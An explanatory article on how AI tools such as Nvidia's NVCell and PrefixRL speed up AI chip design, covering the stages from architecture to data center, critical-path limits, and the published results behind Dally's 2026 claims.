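# How AI speeds up the design of AI chips, and what limits the gain

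## How an AI chip is designed, made and put to work

In March 2026 Bill Dally, chief scientist of the chip company Nvidia, said at the company's GTC conference that redrawing its library of small circuit blocks for a new manufacturing process used to take eight people about ten months. PC Gamer's *Not that we should be at all surprised, but Nvidia leans on AI*, published the following month, quotes him as saying that an AI program now does the job overnight on one graphics processor. If AI can speed up one step of chip design that much, better chips might arrive sooner and run better AI, which might then help design the next chips. How far this goes depends on the other steps.

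Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI, consist largely of multiplications and additions. An AI chip is a processor that can do enormous numbers of these at once. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia and AMD and on Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have also designed their own chips. None of these companies owns the factories that make its AI chips. According to its *2026 Annual Report*, Nvidia hires suppliers for every phase of manufacturing so that it can concentrate on design, quality control, marketing and customer support.

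OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, announced in June 2026, is a convenient example because the companies involved have said who does what. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that OpenAI did the core design. According to OpenAI (2026), Broadcom, a chip company that also helps others develop their chips, handled the implementation in silicon, and the electronics manufacturer Celestica contributes boards and racks. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the chip, and TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* identifies the process as TSMC's 3-nanometer one. The stages run roughly in the order below, though they overlap in practice.

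| Stage | What comes out | Who does it | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A specification of the chip's parts and how they connect | Designer | Thinking and computing |
| RTL | Code for what the circuits do | Designer | Thinking and computing |
| Verification | Evidence that the code matches the specification | Designer | Thinking and computing |
| Physical design | A drawing of every cell and wire | Designer or design partner | Mostly computing |
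| Tape-out | The finished drawing, in the factory's hands | Designer or design partner | A handover |
| Masks and wafers | Silicon discs full of chips | Factory | Physical |
| Packaging | Chips and memory joined in one unit | Factory or packaging contractor | Physical |
| Bring-up | A list of faults, then a working chip | Designer and design partner | Both |
| Volume production | Chips, boards and servers in quantity | Factory and contract manufacturers | Physical |
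| Installation | Running racks in a data center | Data center operator and suppliers | Physical |

### From an idea to a drawing

Architects first decide how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip will have, and how precisely it will store numbers. They have to guess what will be needed, because the AI models it will run may not exist yet. Much of the decision concerns moving data. According to Dally's figures, reported by Computer Weekly (2026), one multiply-and-add on very short numbers uses 10 femtojoules of energy (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule), while fetching the data from memory outside the chip uses about 1,000 times as much. Extra arithmetic units are of little use if memory cannot supply them with data fast enough. At Amazon, the architects start from the whole server system and work backwards to the chip, according to lead architect Ron Diamant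 in Amazon's *Take a look inside the lab where AWS makes custom chips*.

Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code in a hardware description language. For example, a line might set one register (a tiny store for one number) to the sum of two others at every tick of the chip's clock. The code looks a bit like ordinary software, but its lines all describe circuits that operate at the same time. It doesn't specify transistors or the distances between components.

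Verification is the search for mistakes in that code. Engineers simulate the RTL on huge numbers of test cases and compare the results with those of a reference program that behaves as the chip should. For some blocks, they can prove mathematically that no input will give a wrong answer. A mistake found at this stage can be fixed by editing the code and running more simulations. Fixing the same mistake in finished silicon may require a new set of masks and another manufacturing run, so designers put great effort into checking beforehand. Dally called verification the "real long pole" before tape-out, meaning the part that takes longest.

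In physical design, software translates the RTL into a list of small ready-made circuits, finds a position for each, and draws the wires between them. It also checks that every signal arrives before the next clock tick. If a signal arrives late, engineers can move the circuits closer together, choose faster versions of them, or change the RTL. Each of these fixes worsens power, performance or area (abbreviated PPA). A faster circuit, for example, usually needs larger transistors, which take up more room and draw more power.

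### Standard cells and process nodes

The small ready-made circuits are called standard cells. One of the simplest is a NAND gate, which has two inputs and one output. The output is 0 when both inputs are 1, and 1 otherwise. Four transistors are enough to build it. Two are connected in parallel between the power supply and the output, and each conducts when its own input is 0, so a 0 at either input pulls the output up to 1. The other two are connected in series between the output and ground, and each conducts when its own input is 1, so they pull the output down to 0 only when both inputs are 1.

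To turn this gate into a standard cell, someone has to draw its four transistors in a small rectangle, the wires that join them, and the points where outside wires may attach. Cells in a row share the same height, so they fit edge to edge and their power wires line up. A library usually holds the same gate in several sizes, from small and low-power to large and fast, along with other gates and with latches, which store a single bit. Nvidia's library has about 2,500 to 3,000 cells. A chip with billions of transistors uses the common cells many times, so even a little wasted space in one of them adds up.

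A process node is one generation of a factory's manufacturing technology. Amazon's Trainium chips went from 5 nanometers to 3 between the second and third generations, which let the engineers fit in significantly more logic, according to BNN Bloomberg (2026). These figures are now just names for the nodes, and no particular part of a 3-nanometer chip has to measure 3 nanometers. Each node has its own design rules, which set how wide a wire must be, how far it must be from its neighbor, and where it may touch a transistor. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, in its account of Dally's talk, gives wires that are too close together as a typical violation.

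Engineers can't simply shrink the old drawings, because the parts of a cell do not all shrink by the same factor, and sometimes the shape of the transistor itself changes. In the NAND gate, a wire that used to pass between two contacts may no longer fit. Moving it may block another wire, and making room for that one may mean swapping two transistors. An engineer or a program has to work out a new layout for every cell in the library. The RTL is easier to reuse, since a line that adds two numbers means the same thing at any node, though engineers may still rework it to take advantage of the new one.

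### From the drawing to the data center

At tape-out, designers send the finished drawing to the factory. The name comes from the magnetic tapes on which they once delivered their work. After tape-out, they can no longer fix the chip just by editing a file, because they also have to pay for the change.

The factory first makes masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. Machines use light to print each pattern onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Other machines then etch material away or add it, and the process repeats for the next layer. A finished wafer holds about 100 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, each with billions of switches, according to TIME's *Inside Amazon's Race to Build the AI Industry's Biggest Datacenters*. Rami Sinno, who runs silicon engineering at Amazon's chip lab, dropped a wafer in front of the magazine's reporter and estimated the damage at tens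 of thousands of dollars.

After testing and cutting the wafer, the factory or a contractor packages the chips in protective cases. An AI chip's arithmetic units need data quickly, so the packager also mounts stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside them on a shared base with very dense wiring. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung and uses a packaging technology called CoWoS. Some packages also combine several pieces of silicon, or chiplets. According to Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), the MTIA 300 has one chiplet for computing and two for networking, besides its memory. A shortage of any one part can delay the finished product.

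The next stage is bring-up, when engineers in the designer's lab switch on the first packaged chips to find out whether they work. At Amazon this happens after about 18 months of work. Kris King, the lab's director, compared it to "a big overnight party" in Powered by AI's *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab, the chip that's won over Anthropic, OpenAI, even Apple*. The engineers vary voltage and temperature, run real programs, and test the chip alone, on its board and in a server. They can work around some faults in software, but others require a revised design to go back to the factory. In June 2026 OpenAI had samples of its Jalapeño chip running AI models in its lab at the speed and power it planned for production. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* listed the remaining steps as further testing, integration into Celestica's servers and deployment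 in the data center.

Once a sample works, the factory still has to run many more wafers to produce a useful quantity of chips. Contract manufacturers (Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet in Nvidia's case) assemble, test and package the final products. Designers often have to commit money before they know exactly what they will sell. Nvidia, for example, sometimes places orders it cannot cancel or pays deposits to secure capacity. At the data center, the racks need power, cooling and network connections. Meta tries to make this last step easier by using the same chassis, rack and network for three successive chips, so that each new chip can replace the previous one.

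### Two years, and the critical path

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said at GTC that a new hardware project takes about two years to reach the data center. Meta similarly writes that hardware often reaches production two years after the forecasts behind its design, by which time the workloads may have shifted substantially. Amazon's 18 months to the first working sample would also fit this timeline, given the additional time needed to produce and install the chips.

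Meta also says it can ship a new chip roughly every six months. A company can keep that pace even if a new idea takes two years to get from an architect to a data center, because it can work on several generations at once, each reusing chiplets and racks from the one before.

Shortening those two years requires knowing which steps delay the others. Amazon's engineers write a chip's software while their colleagues are still designing the chip. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chip takes 18 months and the software 12, that both start on the same day, and that customers need both. The project takes 18 months. If AI cuts the software work to 6 months, the project still takes 18, and the software is finished a year before the chip. If AI instead cuts the chip work to 9 months, the project takes 12, because the software still takes that long, so saving nine months on the chip brings the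 launch forward by only six.

The critical path is the chain of dependent steps that sets the length of the whole project. In the example, it ran through the chip at first and then moved to the software. Engineers can also shorten a project by starting some of these steps earlier, which takes them off the critical path. Microsoft shortened its Maia 200 chip project this way, without needing AI, by testing the network and liquid cooling ahead of time. According to the company's own account in *Maia 200*, AI models ran on the chip within days of the first packaged part's arrival, and the time from first silicon to first data center rack was less than half that of comparable programs.

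### Labor, calendar time and quality

Claims about AI in chip design often conflate three gains. The first is saved labor, meaning people spend fewer hours on a step. The second is saved calendar time, which here means the whole chip is ready sooner. The third is a better result, with improved power, performance and area (PPA) or fewer mistakes.

Dally's example involves all of them. The step used to take eight people ten months, or 80 person-months of labor. It now takes a night and almost no labor. Dally also said quality improved, with the new cells matching or beating the human ones in size, power and delay. His remark doesn't show how much sooner a new GPU reaches customers. It could arrive ten months earlier if the rest of the project had been waiting for the cells, but hardly any earlier if other engineers were busy writing and checking RTL during that time anyway.

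A design team can turn one kind of gain into another, though. Engineers who no longer redraw cells can help with verification, which shortens the project if verification was holding it up. A team that can redo a step overnight might also keep its old schedule and try many more versions, which gives a better chip on the same date. If that chip needs less power for the same work, a data center with a fixed supply of electricity can run more of them, which may be worth a lot.

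### The hardware feedback loop

In a hardware feedback loop, AI improves chips, the better chips make AI more capable or cheaper, and that AI improves the next chips. A program that helps design a chip accounts for only the first step. OpenAI described such a loop when it announced Jalapeño, saying that the models it serves to users are helping to improve the infrastructure for future models. It also described a broader "flywheel", in which better infrastructure leads to better products, more revenue and more investment. This flywheel could work even if people did all the chip design, so evidence for it doesn't by itself show that AI is speeding up hardware development.

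*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms and training methods of AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories and more chips. In the chip technology loop, which is the relevant one here, AI improves the quality of chips. The paper's central example of this loop is AI taking over all the mental work of research and development at Nvidia, TSMC, ASML (which makes the machines that print chip patterns) and other semiconductor companies. Laying out standard cells is a small part of that work. Dally said he would love to ask an AI for a new GPU and go skiing for a couple of days while it works, but conceded that this is a long way off.

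The three loops also differ in their delays. Davidson and colleagues put the main delay for software at about three months, the time it takes to train a new leading model. New factories take years. The delay for better chips falls in between. They estimate that a factory can start printing a new design within weeks, but that matching the existing stock of AI chips would take around 12 months. The 12-month figure is rough because they base it on how quickly Nvidia's AI chip revenue has doubled.

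How a better chip helps AI depends on whether it is used for training or inference. Training creates a model by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers using large amounts of data. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Amazon named its Trainium and Inferentia chips after the two. According to Meta, GPUs are usually designed for the heaviest training work, and companies then use them for inference as well, often at a higher cost than necessary. Meta designed its MTIA 450 for inference first and gave it twice the memory bandwidth of its previous chip. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and for each piece the chip has to read a large part of the model from memory again, so memory often limits the speed.

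Jalapeño is an inference chip, so it can make an existing model cheaper to run. This helps chip designers whose AI tools run for hours or in many copies. A better training chip can help produce a more capable model. Inference chips can also help with training, because in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for good results, the model must first use inference to produce a large number of attempts.

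## Nvidia's NVCell and the move from ten months to one night

Dally made his remark about cells roughly 24 minutes into an onstage conversation with Google's Jeff Dean in mid-March 2026, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI* (2026) reports that much of the conversation was about other topics, such as communication delays and the energy chips use to move data. The technology press reported the remark in April.

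PC Gamer quotes Dally most fully. NVCell replaced ten months of work by eight people on 2,500 to 3,000 cells, and Dally said its cells match or exceed human-designed ones in size, power and delay. The program appears as "NB-Cell", apparently a mishearing, in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*.

Dally did not explain how NVCell works and wasn't certain which version Nvidia uses ("NVCell 2 or 3"). But Nvidia's researchers had published the method and test results for the first two versions years earlier.

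### How NVCell lays out a cell

The program has to turn a list of transistors and their connections into a drawing that obeys the factory's design rules. Each cell's height is fixed, so the aim is to make it as narrow as possible. *NVCell* (Ren, Fojtik and Khailany, 2021) splits the job into placing the transistors, wiring them together, and repairing any rule violations in the wiring.

PMOS transistors conduct when their input is 0, and NMOS transistors conduct when it is 1. A simple cell has a row of each, and placement means choosing the order within the rows. With 20 transistors in a row there are about 2.4 quintillion possible orders, too many to try, so the program uses simulated annealing. It makes a small random change to the current arrangement by swapping transistors, moving them, or flipping them left to right, then computes a new score. It keeps any change that improves the score.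 It also keeps some that make the score worse, especially early on, because otherwise it could get stuck with a mediocre arrangement that no single change improves.

The score combines the cell's width, any violations of the technology's constraints, and an estimate of how hard the wiring will be, since a compact arrangement is useless if the wires don't fit. To make a quick estimate, the program draws a horizontal line for each wire, from its leftmost connection to its rightmost, and counts how many lines pass over each position. This count missed some failures in which there was enough room for the wires but no way to reach a particular transistor, so Ren and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict whether an arrangement could be wired. The network was right over 92% of the time on cells outside its training set. Using it produced successful layouts for another 9.5% of cells,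 but it was slow, so the program used it only in the last steps of the search.

Nvidia's researchers built a second placer with reinforcement learning, which places one pair of transistors at a time from left to right. It first learned from arrangements found by simulated annealing. It matched the annealing program's width on 84% of new cells, and its cells were 1.3% wider on average. It took seconds, while annealing could take more than an hour on a complicated cell. Two years later, Dally (2023) reported in *GPUs, Deep Learning, and Chip Design* that it was as good as annealing on 97% of cells.

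For the wiring, NVCell uses a maze router, an ordinary program that finds a path between two points on a grid while avoiding existing wires. An early wire can block a later one, so NVCell tries many random orders to produce a set of candidate wirings. To improve on these, a genetic algorithm combines stretches of wire from two candidates, changes some of them at random, and runs the maze router again to fill in missing connections. The repair agent then fixes what violations it can, and a separate program counts the rest. If there are none, the cell is finished. Otherwise the algorithm keeps the candidates with the fewest missing connections and violations, and uses them to produce another generation.

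The repair agent is the part that depends most on reinforcement learning. It takes as input a map of the wires on the lowest layer, where the rules are hardest to satisfy, and the positions of the violations. At each step it chooses one more grid square to fill with metal. It receives a large reward when the number of violations falls and a small penalty for every step, which pushes it towards short repairs. In 2022 Dally compared this to an Atari game and called it "a video game for fixing design rule errors in a standard cell", according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU-powered AI is creating chips with 'better than human design'*.

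Ren and colleagues trained the agent on one cell, a flip-flop (which stores a single bit), and it worked on every other cell they tried. This makes sense because violations occur between wires that are close together, so the same local patterns turn up in many cells. Wiring one flip-flop in many random ways produces many of these patterns.

### A NAND gate from start to finish

For example, a NAND gate with inputs A and B has two PMOS transistors in parallel between power and output, and two NMOS transistors in series between output and ground, with a link between them. Each transistor is a strip of silicon crossed by an electrode, also called a gate, whose voltage controls whether current can flow along the strip. Two neighboring transistors can share the silicon where they meet if both need the same connection there.

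The program might start with both PMOS transistors facing the same way. From left to right, the first has power, gate A and output, and the second has power, gate B and output. The first transistor's output is then next to the second's power connection, so the two can't share silicon and the cell must be wider to keep them apart. Flipping the second transistor changes the row to power, gate A, output, gate B, power, and the two transistors share the output in the middle.

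Now suppose that the NMOS row has B on the left and A on the right. In each column, the upper and lower transistors then need different inputs. A single vertical gate line could have served both, but the program would have to cut it in two and add wires to bring each input to the right place. Reversing the NMOS row gives this arrangement:

| Row | Left end | First gate | Middle | Second gate | Right end |
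|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMOS | Power | A | Output | B | Power |
| NMOS | Output | A | Link | B | Ground |

Another arrangement of the same width has a PMOS row that reads output, A, power, B, output. Its output wire would have to run the full width of the cell, because the output appears at both ends. In the table's version, the wire runs only from the left end to the middle, so the quick wiring estimate favors that version. The difference hardly matters for a NAND gate, but a cell at an advanced node has fewer than five horizontal tracks for wires, according to slides by Ho and colleagues on the second version of NVCell. In a cell with dozens of transistors, a few needlessly long wires can use up all the space.

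Next, the router joins the two output regions and adds a piece of metal for each input, where a wire from outside the cell can attach. If a rule required every piece of metal to be at least three grid squares long, and the piece for B had only two, the agent could extend it to the left or to the right. Extending it to the left would fix this violation but create another, because the new square would be too close to the output wire. There is free space on the right. If removing a violation earns 10 points and each step loses 1 (again, invented numbers), extending the piece to the right earns 9. Going left first would add steps, because the agent would then have to repair the new violation. By playing many such games, the agent learns which additions tend to work.

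### Results on a real library

Ren and colleagues tested NVCell on more than 1,000 single-row cells from an industrial library. It produced error-free layouts for over 92% of them, leaving fewer than 8% for people to lay out. Of the successful layouts, 15% were narrower than the library's own version, by one to eight columns, fewer than 2% were wider, and the rest were the same width. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Ren, Fojtik and Khailany reported success on only 75%.

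The comparison somewhat favors the program, because the library's designers had not tried to make every cell as narrow as possible. Even so, Ren and colleagues found meaningful savings in width on some important arithmetic cells and flip-flops. The effect on a whole chip depends on how often its designers use the cells that shrank. The paper compares widths and gives no figures for power or delay, so the published results support only part of what Dally said in 2026. NVCell also could not handle cells that occupy more than one row.

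On a server with ordinary Intel processors, most cells took seconds to a few minutes, and the largest took a couple of hours. Ren and colleagues used a GPU only to train the agents.

In *NVCell 2*, Ho, Ho and colleagues (2023) tested the new version on 94 cells for which the original NVCell could not produce an error-free layout. The cells had 14 to 114 transistors each and, according to the team's slides, were for TSMC's 5-nanometer process. NVCell 2 produced error-free layouts for 82 of them, which brought its success rate on the whole library of over 1,000 single-row cells to 98.9%.

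Most of the work went into predicting where the wires wouldn't fit. Ho and colleagues first added a measure of crowding to the placement score. For each small window of the cell, it adds the number of contacts that the transistors there need to the number of wires passing through, so a window with six contacts and two passing wires scores 8. Steering the placer away from crowded windows gave 26 error-free cells. Adding a neural network that predicts, column by column, where the wiring will fail raised this to 60. The last 22 came from letting the router choose where outside wires attach to the cell, which the placer used to decide before any wires were there.

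The neural network takes about half a second per prediction, less than a thousandth of the time it takes to actually wire the cell. But the placer runs it after every change, which made placement 4.33 times slower on average. NVCell 2 achieved better coverage but used more computing. Its tests again ran on Intel processors.

Human designers still did slightly better on the hard cells. Of the program's 82 layouts, 21 were narrower than the human version, 35 were the same width and 26 were wider. The program did better across the whole library, with 13.9% of cells narrower and 4.3% wider, because most cells are easier than these. Cells that occupy several rows were left for future research.

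### Language models and other approaches

Running a neural network after every change becomes impractical for cells with hundreds of transistors. One remedy is to give the placer, in advance, groups of transistors that belong close together. In *Novel Transformer Model Based Clustering Method for Standard Cell Design Automation*, Nvidia researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, on error-free layouts to pick these groups. But a company starting on a new node has few such layouts to train on.

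In *Large Language Model (LLM) for Standard Cell Layout Design Optimization*, Ho and Ren (2024) used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already fairly old, to group the transistors. They supplied the list of transistors, the current layout and some advice from human designers. The model could call small programs to look up which transistors share a wire and to score a proposed grouping. After at most 15 rounds it returned its final grouping, and NVCell drew the cell.

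They tried this on 17 complex cells at 2 nanometers, each with 32 to 60 transistors, and got error-free layouts for all 17. The transformer had produced error-free layouts for 13 when trained on 124 layouts at 2 nanometers, and for 16 when trained on 512 layouts at 5 nanometers. An annealing search that used the same scoring program did worse than either starting point, so the language model seems to have contributed something beyond the score.

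The best-known result from this work is a reduction in cell area of up to 19.4%. That figure comes from one cell, which took up 25 columns instead of the 31 needed by the transformer trained at 5 nanometers. The transformer trained at 2 nanometers had already reduced the same cell to 26 columns. The average reduction was under 5%, and none of the comparisons was with a human-drawn layout.

The most recent of these programs, *TOPCELL* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026), changes the circuit before anyone places a transistor. Ho and Ren of NVCell are among its co-authors. In the NAND gate, the chain of two NMOS transistors works equally well with A or B next to the output. Larger cells offer many such choices, and some are much easier to wire than others. TOPCELL uses a language model trained to choose which part of the circuit to rearrange. An ordinary program then makes the change, which guarantees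 that the cell still computes the same function.

Song and colleagues generated 7,918 versions of circuits with three inputs and ran them all through NVCell 2 at 2 nanometers. It could not wire 2,039 of them. They used some of these failures to train a small open-weight model, with reinforcement learning, to rearrange circuits so that NVCell 2 could wire them, and kept the others for testing. NVCell 2 could wire 77.3% of the test circuits after the trained model rearranged them, compared with 53.0% when the same model did so before training. With the much larger GPT-5, the figure was 56.1%. Every general-purpose model in the comparison scored between 48% and 59%, regardless of size. Training on this task seems to have helped more than general ability, at least for models of that generation.

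They also put TOPCELL into an open-source layout program for 7-nanometer cells, where it replaced an exhaustive search. On ten cells, it was 85.91 times faster on average and produced layouts of similar quality. Much of that average comes from one cell, whose run time fell from nearly ten hours to about one minute. The median speedup was about 17 times.

Cell layout can also be automated without reinforcement learning, by using a mathematical solver to search for an arrangement that satisfies all the constraints at once. *An Extended Study of Gear-Ratio-Aware Standard Cell Layout Generation for DTCO Exploration* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) describes a solver that handles placement and wiring simultaneously, for cells with up to 48 transistors. Ren and colleagues had avoided solvers because someone has to express every design rule as a formula and rewrite the formulas by hand for each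 new node. Their repair agent needs only a program that detects violations.

This advantage may be shrinking, because *AutoDRI* (2026) automates much of the work of giving a solver new rules. In a case study, the researchers moved from a process with rules about the spacing of metal pieces to one in which the factory prints continuous metal lines and then cuts them. To support the second process, they only had to add variables to the program's vocabulary for the cuts and for the masks that print them. The program could then lay out the same cell under either set of rules, and the two layouts had very different wiring.

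### The claim in 2021, 2022 and 2026

Dally has made roughly the same claim for years. According to Merritt's *Silicon Express Lanes*, Dally presented NVCell in a keynote at the 2021 Design Automation Conference, where his colleagues published their paper. He repeated the claim in more detail at GTC in 2022.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | 10 people, months | About 10 people, most of a year | 8 people, about 10 months |
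| Work with NVCell | A couple of days | A few days on a couple of GPUs | Overnight on one GPU |
| Left to people | A few challenging cells | 8% of the library | Nothing mentioned |

In 2022 he said that NVCell could lay out 92% of the library with "no design rule or electrical rule errors", Tom's Hardware reported. People could then work on the other 8%. He said 12% of the cells came out smaller than the human version, compared with 15% in the 2021 paper.

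Coverage has since risen to at least the 98.9% that Ho and colleagues reported for single-row cells in 2023. In 2026, Dally didn't mention any cells that NVCell couldn't draw. There may no longer be any, or he may have left them out of a short conversational answer. Any remaining gap would matter most for multi-row cells, which neither published version could draw. Nvidia may have added support for them since, and its 2,500 to 3,000 cells may well include some.

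The program has also become faster. If "a few days" means three and "a couple of GPUs" means two, the job needed 144 GPU-hours in 2022. A twelve-hour night on one GPU is a twelfth of that, which leaves about 14 to 17 seconds for each cell in the library. The published versions of NVCell often needed minutes per cell, so Nvidia must have sped up the program a great deal or found a way to run many cells at once. Neither paper describes such a run, and Dally is the only source for the overnight figure.

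The amount of human work that NVCell replaces has barely changed since 2022. By then it had already cut the wait from ten months to three days, a reduction of about 99%. The later cut from three days to one night saves another two and a half days, which is convenient but would not have made headlines. PC Gamer pointed out in 2026 that NVCell was hardly new by then.

The ten-month figure for the human work is rough. In their 2023 slides, Ho and colleagues gave the time to design a library as "a few months" and wrote that layout was still done mostly by hand. They were probably describing the industry in general, and other companies may have smaller libraries or larger teams, so ten months is not a safe assumption for estimating the savings elsewhere.

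### What 80 person-months are worth

Eighty person-months is almost seven years of work for one engineer, and some of that work remains. If the leftover cells took average effort, the 8% left over in 2022 would require 6.4 person-months, and the 1.1% of single-row cells that NVCell 2 failed on would require less than one. The real numbers are probably higher, since these are the hardest cells to draw. Engineers also have to set up the program for the new rules and simulate the finished cells to measure their speed and power use.

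Building NVCell also took labor. The 2021 paper has three authors and the 2023 paper has eight. If three people spent two years on the first version (a guess), that would be 72 person-months, nearly as much as one port saves. The effort is worthwhile because Nvidia can reuse the program at each new node, while a team working by hand has to start over.

NVCell could make a chip arrive at most ten calendar months sooner, because the eight people worked in parallel. The actual saving can't be worked out from these figures, because it depends on when the factory's rules become available and when the rest of the design needs the cells.

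Suppose the chip's RTL will be ready for physical design in month 12. If the factory supplies its design rules at the start of the project, a human team finishes the cell library in month 10, two months before it is needed, so drawing the cells overnight with NVCell doesn't finish the chip any sooner. If the rules arrive in month 6, the human team finishes in month 16, and NVCell saves the four months everyone else would have spent waiting for the cells. It would save the full ten months only if the RTL was already finished when the rules arrived.

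Speed also lets engineers redraw a library many times. A program that finishes overnight could produce about 300 libraries in the ten months that eight people once needed for one. A factory may revise its rules while a process is still in development, and the program can redraw the library after each revision. A chip designer can also test how different cell heights or wire spacings affect a complete design before choosing one. Engineers call this design-technology co-optimization. Ren and colleagues gave it as a reason for automating layout in their workshop paper, and it is the purpose of Cheng and colleagues' solver.

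Nvidia already had most of this speedup in 2022, so any large effect on its schedule should show up in the release dates of the GPUs it has designed since.

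## Nvidia's PrefixRL and smaller arithmetic circuits

PrefixRL, which Dally also described at GTC in 2026, is meant to produce better circuits and doesn't shorten the design schedule. It designs adders, the circuits that add two binary numbers, and a few related circuits. PC Gamer quotes Dally as saying that engineers have studied this problem since the 1950s, and that the program's "totally bizarre designs" are 20 or 30% better than human ones.

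### Why addition is slow

Binary addition works like addition on paper, except that a column overflows as soon as it contains two 1s. Here is 11 + 5:

| | Column 3 | Column 2 | Column 1 | Column 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect on carries | Passes one on | Passes one on | Passes one on | Produces one |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Column 0 contains two 1s, so its sum is 0 and a 1 carries over to the left. Each of the other columns contains a single 1, which makes two with the incoming carry, so it also gives 0 and carries a 1. The last carry becomes a fifth digit, and the answer is 10000, or 16. The simplest adder, the ripple-carry adder, works this way. Column 3 can't finish until the carry has come through all the columns before it, and a 64-bit adder has 64 columns.

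Faster adders do most of their computation before the carry arrives. Two 1s in a column always produce a carry, a single 1 passes on any carry that comes in, and two 0s stop it. A group of neighboring columns can also produce, pass on or stop a carry. An upper and a lower group together produce a carry if the upper group produces one, or if the lower group produces one and the upper group passes it on. Together they pass on an incoming carry only if both groups do. The small circuit that applies these rules to two groups is called a node (unrelated to a process node).

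To add four-bit numbers, an adder needs the results for columns 1 to 0, 2 to 0 and 3 to 0. A ripple-carry adder computes them with three nodes in a row. The first node combines column 1 with column 0, the second combines column 2 with the first node's result, and the third combines column 3 with the second node's result.

A parallel prefix adder combines columns in a tree. In the first step, one node combines columns 1 and 0, which together produce a carry in the example, while another combines columns 3 and 2, which together pass one on. In the second step, one node combines column 2 with columns 1 to 0, and another combines columns 3 to 2 with columns 1 to 0. Both produce a carry, as before. The tree has four nodes instead of three, but no signal goes through more than two of them. The extra node adds area, but the smaller depth (the length of the longest chain of nodes) saves time.

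The trade is much steeper at 64 bits. Brent–Kung, Sklansky and Kogge–Stone are standard arrangements that carry their inventors' names:

| 64-bit arrangement | Nodes | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-carry | 63 | 63 |
| Brent–Kung | 120 | 10 |
| Sklansky | 192 | 6 |
| Kogge–Stone | 321 | 6 |

Kogge–Stone uses more nodes than Sklansky, but none of them feeds more than two others. One node in the Sklansky adder has to feed 32 others, and driving that many gates takes time or bigger transistors. There are also irregular arrangements between these two designs, up to 2^465 of them for a 32-bit adder.

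### Adder design as a game

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) turned the search into a game on a grid. Each square stands for a possible node. For example, square (3,2) is the node that covers columns 3 to 2. In a four-bit adder, the squares for the inputs and outputs are always filled, so only (2,1), (3,1) and (3,2) are optional. A 64-bit adder has 1,953 optional squares.

A move adds or deletes one optional node. A fixed procedure then reconnects the circuit and supplies any node that is missing, so every position in the game is a working adder. From the four-bit ripple-carry adder there are three possible moves:

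| Node added | Total nodes | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| (3,2) | 4 | 2 |
| (2,1) | 4 | 3 |
| (3,1) | 5 | 3 |

Adding (3,2) gives the tree from the example. Adding (2,1) uses an extra node without shortening the longest chain. Adding (3,1) is worse still, because it depends on the result for columns 2 to 1, so the procedure has to add (2,1) as well.

Counting nodes is not enough to tell whether a move improves a real adder, so after each move an open-source synthesis tool turns the arrangement into gates, resizes or duplicates some of them, inserts buffers to strengthen signals, and measures area and delay. The tool can make the same arrangement small and slow or large and fast, so it tries four target delays. The program fits a curve through the four results and picks the point that best matches the agent's weighting of area and delay. The reward is the reduction in area and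 delay since the previous move.

Each agent has its own fixed weighting of area and delay. Suppose, with invented numbers on a common scale, that adding a node adds 2 points of area and cuts delay by 5 points. The move earns 1.5 points for an agent that weights the two equally, but loses 1.3 for one that puts 90% of the weight on area. Roy and colleagues used 15 weightings to produce adders ranging from small to fast. According to Dally, Nvidia wants an adder that "barely meets timing" and is otherwise as small and low-power as possible. Finishing well before the clock tick has no benefit if other circuits need the full time.

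The agent chooses its moves with a Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much adding or deleting each node would improve the circuit's area and delay. The input is the grid, with four numbers per square: whether a node is there, whether the agent may delete it, how deep it lies, and how many other nodes it feeds. The estimates include later rewards, discounted by 25% for each further move, so the agent can make the circuit worse at first if later moves are likely to improve it. During training, the agent makes some moves at random, and the training program adjusts the network so that its estimates better match the measured rewards. Training used no human designs except the starting points, which were the ripple-carry and Sklansky adders.

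Synthesis took about 36 seconds for each 64-bit adder, and training took half a million moves. To test whether training needed synthesis, Roy and colleagues trained other agents on a simple formula that used only the number of nodes and how many others each one feeds. Judged by the formula, the resulting 32-bit adders beat earlier published ones, with 11.7% less area at the shortest delay. But after synthesis, the Sklansky arrangement, which dates from 1960, could be both smaller and faster than these adders, so training did need synthesis.

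### The results and their baselines

Several percentages are in circulation, and they don't all refer to the same comparison.

| Result | Compared with | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit adder up to 16.0% smaller | Earlier published adders | Equal delay, open-source tools |
| 64-bit adder up to 30.2% smaller | Earlier published adders | Equal delay, open-source tools |
| 64-bit adder 25% smaller | A leading commercial tool's adder | Equal delay |
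| "20 or 30% better" | "Human designs" | Dally named no measure |

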